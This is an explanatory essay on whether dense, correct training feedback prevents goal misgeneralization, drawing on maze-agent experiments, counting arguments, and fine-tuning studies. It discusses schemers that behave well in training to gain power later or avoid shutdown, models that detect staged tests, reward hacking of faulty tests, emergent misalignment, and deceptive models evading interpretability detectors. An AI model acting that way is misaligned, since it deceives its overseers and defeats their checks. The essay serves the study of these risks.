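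Designers may also foresee a situation but be unable to create it safely. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. For a long time, the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. That changes when the system becomes able to secretly break into other computers and use stolen money to bribe the reviewers. Developers can't let it actually do this just to mark the action as bad, so they would have to build an imitation of the situation. If the system can recognize the imitation, it can behave well there and differently elsewhere. Being in a test is then another feature that stays the same throughout training, and adding more tests doesn't vary it.

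Other situations are hard to include because nobody could give correct feedback on them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that developers train to answer honestly, using evaluations that are always correct during training. The system may instead learn to give the answer the evaluator would approve. Training can separate these two policies only if it includes correct feedback on a question that the evaluator would get wrong. Developers can arrange this by withholding evidence from a weaker evaluator and checking the answers themselves, but not for questions that would mislead every evaluator they have.

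## What decides among the policies that fit the training

Several policies usually remain in the consistent set, however varied the training situations are. On a common account, feedback first rules out the policies that score badly, and inductive bias then determines which of the rest is learned. On this account, denser feedback can only help, because it leaves fewer policies for inductive bias to decide among.

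Inductive bias can break ties between policies that fit the training equally well, and it can also outweigh a small difference in fit. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith compares it to a scientist's preference for a simple theory over a complicated one that fits the observations slightly better.

Suppose a network and its training method favour policy A over policy B by 1,024 to 1, or ten bits. If the feedback favours B by 8 to 1, or three bits, A is still favoured overall by 128 to 1. Real training doesn't calculate odds like this, but the example shows why it can produce a policy that earns slightly less reward than another.

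Inductive bias can also keep shaping a network after the feedback has no errors left to correct. Some networks stop making errors on their training examples while still making many on new ones. With further training on the same examples, their errors on new ones fall again. One explanation Carlsmith mentions is that the extra training gives inductive bias more time to act.

### Colour, shape and the corner of the maze

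Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place in a maze each time, so "go to yellow things" and "go to diagonal lines" earned the same reward. To see which goal the agent had learned, they then put a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the maze. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 episodes where the red line didn't block its way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines, but correct generalization if they wanted it to go to yellow things.

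Inductive bias evidently depends on details that a designer might not think to check. Brown and Young's maze agents used the same training algorithm and broad type of network as the agents that preferred colour, but shape generally influenced them more than colour did. The effect varied with the object. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour.

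In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers because the corner no longer showed exactly where the cheese was.

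### Several goals in one network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and colleagues, studies one of these agents. The agent trained in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 area. By the end of training, it got the cheese in nearly every episode. In mazes with cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In a follow-up analysis, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner tested four properties of the maze that seemed to predict where it would go. They found strong evidence that two of them influenced the agent and weak evidence for a third. The fourth was a statistical artefact.

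Turner argues that this behaviour refutes the tie-breaker picture. The goal "go to the corner" did not maximize reward in training, since the cheese was usually in one of the other 24 squares. If reward took priority over inductive bias, Turner says, training should have produced an agent that always went to the cheese. Instead the network learned several goals, which Turner calls shards, and each was more active in some situations than others. For example, cheese attracted the mouse more strongly when it was near.

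This is a good argument against the idea that training installs a single goal, but it is less convincing against the idea that reward comes first, because two goals can together earn full reward when one alone would not. The policy "head for the top-right region, then go to any cheese nearby" succeeds in every training maze, so it belongs to the consistent set. Step-by-step feedback in the same mazes wouldn't remove it either, because the cheese is always in that region and a marker would approve of each step towards the region. Feedback can therefore rule out a goal as a complete policy without ruling it out as part of one.

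A critic replying to Turner asked whether anyone holds the tie-breaker view. A network that memorized its training data would get the best possible training score, so if training always put score first, networks would almost always memorize. They often learn general rules instead, so inductive bias must do more than break ties. Turner and the critic seem to agree on this.

Other readers suspected that the mouse's mixed behaviour came from a weak training method. One offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that learns to predict its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, compared with 69% for the agent in the study. Turner thought the agent was strong enough, because a network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even the agent trained with cheese in a 15-by-15 region sometimes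 went to the corner. But if the reader's prediction is right, some training methods are much less likely than others to produce such mixed behaviour.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence on how training history shapes goals. Their main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve of them each learned to reach a different object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, each trained further to reach a red or black object. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. In the tests described earlier, Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each of the 276 pairs of objects.

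They gave each object a score, s, for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Excluding near ties, these scores predicted nearly 90% of the choices not used to calculate them, although nothing in training required such consistency. An agent that preferred rings to crosses, crosses to pluses and pluses to rings would have earned just as much reward, and no set of scores could describe its preferences. The figure measures how consistent an agent's preferences were once researchers had observed most of them. Predicting those preferences from the training alone is harder.

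Brown and Young also attempted the harder task, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences by ten numbers, although the network itself has 4.8 million parameters. In simplified form, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its features. Training to reach an object changes these values in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p × (1 − p),

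where p is the probability that the agent reaches the object and τ is a constant. The change shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ. After that, more reward for reaching the same object has no effect.

Suppose this ceiling is 2, all values start at zero, and the agent learns about every feature equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red diamond is then already worth 1, because it is red. If the agent next trains on red diamonds, their value can rise by only 1 more before it reaches the ceiling, so red and diamond gain half a point each.

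| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The agents in the last two rows trained on the same two objects, with correct rewards throughout, but ended up with opposite preferences. Each prefers the object it trained on first and would choose it about 62% of the time. Early preferences also persisted in Brown and Young's real agents. For example, one that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

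In the full method, features differ in how strongly they drive generalization, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The researchers estimated these effects from the agents' choices. The estimated strength was 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamonds and 1.59 for black. These numbers in effect measure the network's inductive bias, and they match the behaviour of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond.

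To test the method, Brown and Young expanded the collection to 298 agents, many of which had trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze. They compared the full method with one version that ignored the order of the stages and another that used only the last stage.

| Information used | Correct predictions | Correct predictions, leaving out attempts that reached neither object |
|---|---|---|
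| Both stages in order | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Both stages, order ignored | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Last stage only | 77.28% | 71.69% |

These percentages are for the agents the researchers used to fit the method, but its average error was barely higher for agents they held back. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages much better than chance. However, the study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one simple task, and trained each agent only once.

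Earlier training clearly mattered, but its order mattered much less on average. Order strongly affected the real agents only when the two objects shared a feature.

The timing of feedback may therefore matter as well as the amount. If an agent already pursues a proxy that earns positive feedback, much more of that feedback may do little to change what it values, even if the same feedback would have led it to a better goal at the start. Brown and Young didn't test this, because their agents all received the same kind of reward at every step. Park and colleagues found that dense rewards worked best after a period of sparse ones, which also suggests that timing matters, although they measured performance and not goals.

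### Counting the goals that fit

Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so some people try to predict future systems' goals by counting the goals that would fit their training. Carlsmith applies this argument to schemers, systems that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, either the one the designers reward or something that closely tracks it. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness, because good behaviour in training would help it achieve any of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

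Carlsmith doubts this "strict" version because it assumes that gradient descent is equally likely to select any model that fits. Similarly, we can't predict where someone who loves Mexican food will eat just from knowing that a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a good reason to think that training will avoid it. *Summing Up Scheming AIs* lists the assumptions: advanced systems would pursue goals and understand their own situation, many different goals would make scheming worthwhile, and schemers would do almost as well as possible in training.

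A large imbalance in the count need not be decisive. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. Carlsmith points out that if each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps would make up the difference, and a large training run might have more than a million. However, the selection would have to favour non-schemers, and marks on behaviour that a schemer would imitate perfectly don't do that, however dense they are. It would have to come from something else, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

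In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions of the argument. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples are useless on new sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and a function that fits the examples can give any answer to the remaining pairs, so the number of such functions has more than 430 million digits.

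Networks are also capable of generalizing badly, since researchers have deliberately trained some to get nearly every training example right and do no better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these bad networks are often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the nearby bad networks stayed below 53%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of bad solutions can't be used to predict how often gradient descent finds them, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

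Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Many different parameter settings can produce the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. Suppose the parameters hold 100 bits. A rule that needs 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it, while a rule that needs 90 has only 2¹⁰ settings. If training picked settings at random from those that fit, it would find the simple rule 2⁷⁰ times as often as the complicated one, which could explain why networks learn to add.

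This corrected count can still favour unintended goals. Suppose that, out of 100 bits, the machinery for planning takes 20 and a goal takes another 30. Then 2⁵⁰ settings give a planner with the intended goal, but 2⁸⁰ give a planner with any goal. If nearly all of these planners would behave well in training in order to get what they want later, good behaviour rules out few of them. That assumption is the weak point, because planning a deception takes extra computation, which training may penalize, and simple agents like those in CoinRun can't do it at all.

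One commenter on the essay cites CoinRun as evidence against the pessimists. The coin was randomly placed in 2% of training levels. A vast number of odd policies would get the coin in those levels and do something else in new ones, yet training mostly produced agents that went for the coin. This is encouraging for cases where training includes at least a few situations that distinguish between policies, but not for cases where it includes none. Belrose and Pope's evidence has a similar limit. A network that adds correctly has found a rule that works for more problems like those in training. But two rules fitted the training of the agent that chose the yellow gem equally well, so its success in training didn't show which one it would follow. Belrose and Pope's objection defeats the strict counting argument, but an estimate of 0.1% needs positive evidence about inductive bias in advanced systems,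 and there is little of it.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why the choice of what to count matters so much. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line drawn across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the line joins two random points on the edge, 1/2 if it passes through a random point on a radius at right angles to that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point in the circle. A "random" line has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and a "random" goal likewise has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it.

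A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless someone designed the space to favour them. The post's author replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the less the counting method resembles how developers actually train AI systems.

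The hopeful argument about density has the same problem, because it also relies on counting policies. Suppose training has a 30% chance of producing the intended policy, a 60% chance of producing one easily learned proxy, and a 10% chance of producing one of 1,000 other unintended policies. Dense feedback that rules out all 1,000 removes 99.9% of the unintended policies. If the remaining chances keep their proportions, the chance of an unintended policy falls only from 70% to 67%. Feedback that rules out just the proxy would cut that chance to 25%.

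### What pretraining contributes

The maze agents started from random parameters, but a language model has already learned to predict text in pretraining when reinforcement learning starts. If a model learned one bit from each of 10 trillion pretraining tokens, it would have about two million times as many bits as DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have learned from its 5.3 million pass-or-fail scores. Most of these bits concern facts and wording, but some concern how people behave and what they want.

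This helps explain how a few bits of reward can transform a language model's performance. Pass-or-fail scores work well when the model already succeeds occasionally, because training then only has to make success more frequent. They can't realistically teach a model a language from scratch. For the same reason, developers often give a model examples of a new kind of task before starting reinforcement learning on it.

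Developers often also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. Belrose and Pope describe this kind of training as a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and r(y) is the reward for it, the ideal result of training is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially solves a problem by method A 8% of the time and by method B 2% of the time, and fails the other 90%. If both methods earn the same reward and each success counts for 100 times as much as a failure, training raises A to about 73% and B to about 18%. The model succeeds far more often, but it still uses A four times as often as B. The reward selected success, and pretraining determined the kind of success.

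Marks on each step shift this ratio from where pretraining left it only if they favour one method over the other. When they do, dense feedback can make a large difference quickly, because the model already knows both methods. Real training may depart from the formula, since chance can make one method more common early on and training can then reinforce it.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Human text contains many examples of people being honest and helpful, so a language model may learn the intended goal far more easily than a network that starts from random parameters would. But as Belrose and Pope acknowledge, training data can contain contradictory patterns of behaviour, and researchers don't yet know which will have more influence in unfamiliar situations. Developers can try to strengthen the intended patterns beforehand by adding suitable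 documents to the training text.

Even an unlikely tendency can become common if training rewards it. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts needs only about 20 bits of selection to become as common as all other behaviours combined. It would probably never appear in a short training run, but it probably would over millions of attempts, and sparse reward could then bring out a tendency that nobody had noticed in the original model.

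## Behaviour and the motivation behind it

The usual reply to the hopeful argument is that feedback constrains what a system does in training but doesn't determine why. Whether this adds anything to the point about coverage depends on what "why" means.

In one sense, a system's motivation is a pattern in its behaviour across all possible situations, including those it will never encounter. The CoinRun agent is motivated to go right, in this sense, if it would go right wherever the coin was. Shah and colleagues use "goal" in this way. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris similarly describe motivations as a way to model a system's inputs and outputs, and make no claim about its internal mechanisms.

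On this view, two systems that would act the same way in every possible situation have the same motivation. So if feedback doesn't determine a system's motivation, it also doesn't determine what the system would do in at least one situation, usually one that training left out. The reply therefore restates the point about coverage.

Motivation can also mean whatever inside the system causes its behaviour. That cause is already at work during training. When the coin is at the right-hand end, an agent that follows the coin and an agent that heads right make the same moves, but only the first has to compute where the coin is. Someone who could inspect those computations could tell the agents apart without moving the coin. Trinh and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in the CoinRun agent's internal features.

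The cause of a behaviour matters for safety mainly because it helps predict what the system will do, and it needn't resemble a human motive. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI system with alien motivations can still be safe in the situations that matter.

### Changing a motivation without determining it

Even if dense feedback does not determine a system's motivation, it still affects that motivation in ordinary training. The same parameters produce a network's behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar situations, and every update changes them.

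Suppose an agent moves right with probability

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁c + w₂)),

where c is 1 if the coin is to the right, −1 if it is to the left and 0 if there is no coin. The weight w₁ measures how strongly the agent follows the coin, and w₂ how strongly it favours going right regardless. In training the coin is always to the right, so each reward for moving right raises both weights by the same amount. Suppose w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 1, and training adds 2 to each.

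| Position of the coin | Chance of moving right before training | Chance of moving right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as in training | 73% | 99% |
| No coin | 73% | 95% |
| Left | 73% | 73% |

The agent now responds to the coin, which it used to ignore, and it behaves differently on levels with no coin, which it never saw in training. The feedback has changed its motivation. But when the coin is to the left, its choice depends on w₂ − w₁, which stays at 1 however many moves the trainer marks. Real networks learn some features faster than others, so the difference would probably change, but the direction would depend on inductive bias.

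*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that training can also shape motivations too closely to the reward. In the hypothetical brain-like systems it considers, motivations approximate the reward more and more accurately as training continues, until the system exploits errors in the reward function, which would be a problem of incorrect feedback.

Training might also weaken a motivation that it never penalizes. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a system that pursues reward only as a means to another goal could come to pursue it for its own sake. The system never acts on that other goal during training, so the circuitry for it might atrophy. However, disuse does not reliably remove an unwanted motivation. Some of the bracket-labelling networks that Li and colleagues trained apparently kept a bad rule that they no longer applied to familiar strings.

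### Different motivations, same training behaviour

Shah and colleagues describe a harder case for dense feedback than CoinRun. They imagine two very knowledgeable and intelligent AI systems. The intended model does its task as the designers want. The deceptive model has some other goal, but it does the task too because it knows the designers may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training and would receive the same feedback on every step, so denser feedback can't favour one over the other.

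In CoinRun, the two goals coincided because of where the designers had put the coin, and moving it separated them. The deceptive model deliberately behaves like the intended one. It would also behave well in any new training situation where it expected the designers to catch bad behaviour, so more varied training might not make the two models behave differently. They would differ when the deceptive model believed it could get away with acting on its own goal. Training still omits the situations where their behaviour differs, but trainers can't safely include them.

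The example shows that two such systems could exist, but not that training is likely to produce the deceptive one. Shah and colleagues assume the deceptive system's goal and its knowledge of its situation.

Mallen and Shlegeris explain how training could favour such a system. They treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives a pattern more influence if the actions it causes earn reward. They predict which motivations will be influential after deployment by asking what each would lead a capable system to do in training, and whether those actions would strengthen that motivation.

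Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for its score from a reward model. In a simple version of their model, three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | Likely behaviour after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking: the system wants reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake | Doing what training rewards achieves this directly | It may keep doing whatever seems likely to earn reward or keep it in use |
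| Scheming: the system has a long-term goal, such as making paperclips | Doing what training rewards gives it influence that it can later use | It tries to gain power |
| A kludge: the system has many narrow motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together, the motivations cover everything that training rewards | It depends on the motivations, and may closely resemble training behaviour |

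Mallen and Shlegeris mostly worry about flawed rewards, which can favour all three other motivations over the one the developers intended. If every reward is correct, the intended motivation can do as well as the others, but the rewards still don't favour it.

Process supervision may discourage a system from caring about results, but Mallen and Shlegeris say it has no effect on how strongly training selects for schemers. A schemer tries to satisfy whatever standard the developers use, so it would try to score well on each step if its steps were graded, just as it would try to pass the tests.

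This claim is too strong for schemers that make mistakes. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves note that a schemer may mistake a test for a real opportunity and lose its influence. Suppose a schemer takes one visibly bad step in every 10,000, usually without affecting the final result. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, someone marking every step would find about ten of these, while outcome feedback might reveal none. Denser feedback therefore helps against a clumsy schemer, but less as the schemer gets better at hiding.

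Mallen and Shlegeris think that an inductive bias towards simplicity may favour one general motivation over many narrow ones, while a bias towards speed may favour the narrow ones, because a system with narrow motivations doesn't have to work out how each action serves a distant goal. They also list the counting argument for schemers as a consideration.

More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent, but it might favour more dangerous motivations in systems that understand how they are trained. A system with a patchwork of narrow motivations may do badly in a new training environment where none of them applies. A system motivated by reward, or by gaining power later, can work out what the new environment rewards. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen this general motivation, which could replace a fairly harmless set of habits. Mallen and Shlegeris think this may not happen if developers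 use only a few kinds of reward function, since one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

Testing after training can also favour schemers. Developers can offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful and reject the system if it accepts. A system that wants reward would accept, but a schemer that wants to be deployed would refuse. If developers have no other way to detect schemers, such tests could leave them with more capable ones.

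### What good behaviour can show

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes the main difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't give a powerful AI system a real chance to take control just to see whether it refuses. They have to train and test it where bad behaviour would do little damage, and its good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous situations on the first try.

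Carlsmith still thinks behavioural evidence can be very powerful. People trust a close friend not to kill them even though the friend has never had the chance. Developers can test an AI system on a huge range of inputs, change one detail at a time and see how different kinds of training affect the results. They could eventually test it far more thoroughly than anyone tests people in positions of trust.

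One of his examples involves a button that gives an AI system more computing power, which would help it with almost any task. Developers train it not to press the button, but never let it talk to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict what it will do when it meets them, the developers can leave fans of other teams out of training too. If the system doesn't press the button the first time it meets each of these groups, it probably won't press it when it meets Dolphins fans either.

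That inference fails if the system is trying to mislead the developers. A schemer might leave the button alone in every test because it expects a better opportunity later. It might also recognize a staged opportunity as fake. Some opportunities, such as those that depend on large advances in technology, would be especially hard to stage. Carlsmith therefore thinks that studying behaviour alone is not enough to identify a sufficiently capable schemer. The disagreement about dense feedback depends partly on how likely scheming is.

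### Same code, different context

Testing whether the same outputs can teach a model different things does not require a deceptive system. Several experiments have tested this by fine-tuning language models, which means training them further on example responses. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in a response, so the feedback is very dense.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the best-known of these experiments, which Betley and others published in 2025. In the original study, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

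The researchers also trained models on a control set with the same insecure code, but in which the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned. The researchers explained this by pointing out that the requests gave a reason for the code that didn't involve bad intentions.

The two sets contained the same outputs but in response to different requests. Giving insecure code to people who ask for it is a different policy from giving it to people who want working code, so the experiment doesn't show that identical behaviour in identical situations can generalize in different ways. It also isn't a case of goal misgeneralization, because insecure code is the wrong answer to an ordinary coding request.

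But the difference in policy doesn't explain why the effect spread from code to medical advice. A shared internal cause could, if training on the unrequested insecure code strengthened something like a malicious character. Dubiński and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Wang and colleagues, who found features in a model's internal representations that control emergent misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the control set again with a newer model, GPT-4.1, and found that the set's apparently harmless context had not fully prevented misalignment. The model behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code almost never did so. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

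They found the same pattern after other attempts to prevent emergent misalignment:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
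| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Good examples greatly reduced the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but some remained when a prompt resembled the bad examples. When misbehaviour appeared, it was still broad, including deception and extreme views as well as harmful advice. This suggests that a cue can activate a general tendency. However, the researchers measured only the models' answers, so the results don't show what the tendency consists of inside the network.

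### Changing the prompt during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training to produce the behaviour they don't want the model to pick up. They remove the instruction before using the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish" but the answers stayed the same, it later answered in English, though still often in capitals.

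A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come closer to goal misgeneralization because the training answers were correct. In one, users proposed solutions, all correct, to problems about greatest common divisors, and the model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and then work through the problem step by step.

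The training examples fitted both "confirm correct solutions" and "confirm whatever the user proposes". Training made the model more likely to confirm wrong solutions, even though it had trained on every word of the correct working. This is a fairly direct example of dense, correct feedback failing to rule out an unintended policy. Most of the added instructions that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced the problem, but the wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

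In the other experiment, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. All the training reviews that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and all the others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience made it rely on this shortcut less afterwards. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern.

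Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the coin example, the size of each update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the agent already gives to the rewarded action. If an instruction raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the update would be a ninth as large.

The meaning of the instruction matters too. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob". This instruction worked about as well as one that mentioned Spanish directly. A similar instruction about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour generally work poorly.

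Wichers and colleagues found that the better an instruction was at producing a behaviour before training, the better it usually was at preventing that behaviour. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth, none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training, so choosing an instruction by this measure failed.

These results show that the number and correctness of training signals don't by themselves determine how a model generalizes, because training on the same answers in different contexts can produce different behaviour. But the instruction is part of the situation, as it was in the insecure-code experiment. A model may learn to speak Spanish when told to, and describing that policy doesn't require any reference to motives.

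Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour when a trigger is present. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers consistent with Adolf Hitler's biography, and inoculated it by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name in the format used in those examples. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behaviour.

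Training a model on its own outputs may reduce misgeneralization. GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, along with an instruction to give false answers. When later given the same instruction with questions on other subjects, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false training answers and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar test with a different model, training on written reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate to 3.1%.

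These were small fine-tuning experiments, and inoculation may work better in full-scale reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers used it in that setting to reduce emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that the company has begun using it to train Claude. The tests behind that result left out the training instruction, so they don't rule out a hidden trigger.

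### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 case study in which removing an instruction from the training prompts increased reward hacking, here meaning code written to pass a faulty test instead of solving the problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included an incorrect test and told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. It did so in 28% of its attempts.

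The researchers kept only honest solutions, checking them with a language model and by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions and the reasoning that led to them, but left out the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems from the same distribution, the model hacked more often than before. When they trained it on the same solutions with the instruction left in, it hacked less often. Every final answer in the training data was correct in both cases.

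This seems to show that a model can learn a bad motivation from perfect feedback, but training directly encouraged the model to think about passing the tests, even when it went on to solve the problem honestly. About half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% identified an incorrect test.

The experiment shows that marking final answers perfectly is not enough. Marking every step perfectly might still work, since a careful marker could have rejected some of the reasoning. In that respect, the experiment supports the case for denser feedback. The researchers didn't train a model on the solutions alone, so they couldn't tell whether the solutions also passed on some of the tendency to hack.

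Training on the same solutions without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. Models with a strong tendency to hack may therefore learn mainly from the honest answers, while those with a weak tendency may learn more from the suspect reasoning.

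### Feedback on internal computation

A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of what causes its answers. Carlsmith notes that it is often unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to influence the internal process. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025), for example, leaves the training data unchanged and constrains the internal representations a model uses while it learns. Model spec midtraining teaches a model about its intended values before fine-tuning.

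Shah and colleagues propose giving feedback on a model's computations as well as its outputs. Interpretability tools, which developers use to work out what a network is computing, might help them select models that behave well for good reasons. The tools would be especially useful against deception, because deception requires knowledge that the model's actions are not what its designers want. If the tools could detect this knowledge, developers could penalize a deceptive model during training even in situations where it behaved exactly like the intended one. Developers could also use other models to look for signs of deception, particularly models that share some of the original model's parameters or internal activity.

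Suppose a detector flags 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of intended ones. If developers test 100 models, half of them deceptive, they will pass about 5 deceptive models and 47 or 48 intended ones. The share of deceptive models falls from 50% of those tested to about 10% of those passed, even though the two kinds produce identical outputs.

Interpretability tools are limited because, as Shah and colleagues point out, training may produce a deceptive model that also evades them. If training repeatedly changes a model until the detector stops flagging it, the 90% detection rate may no longer apply. The model might have stopped being deceptive, or it might now represent the deception in a way the detector misses.

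Mallen and Shlegeris are somewhat more hopeful about detailed internal measurements. A system can choose what it writes to please a grader, but it may not be able to deliberately control how its low-level computations look. Even so, training could change those computations in ways that fool the detector without the system planning it. Mallen and Shlegeris place process supervision and internal measurement on a spectrum, because feedback on finer steps can come closer to judging the computation itself.

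Carlsmith suggests that developers can reduce the risk by using a detector to check models after training instead of training against its results. Repeatedly changing the training method until models pass the check can still favour hidden deception, but probably more slowly. A more basic difficulty is that very capable systems may use concepts that people can't understand, in which case developers might not know which computations to reward.

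## Feedback that explains why

A trainer could tell a system why its behaviour was correct, instead of inspecting its computations. In the original CoinRun levels, a good mark for moving right doesn't show which goal the trainer has in mind. She is much more likely to say "you were right to go for the coin" if she wants the agent to get the coin than if she wants it to move right.

Unlike a step mark, the comment depends on the trainer's reason for approving the move. Suppose an observer again starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of "go right". If the trainer would make the comment half the time when she wants the coin, and 1% of the time when she wants the agent to go right, the odds become 10 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.5, or 1 to 5, which favours the coin. A single comment on an ordinary level can shift the odds in a way that 50,000 step marks could not, because it also implies something about levels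 where the coin is somewhere else.

Making the feedback longer doesn't help by itself. A page of advice on when to jump and which monsters to avoid would leave the odds at 10 to 1. Even the comment about the coin leaves some questions open, such as what to do in a level with two coins.

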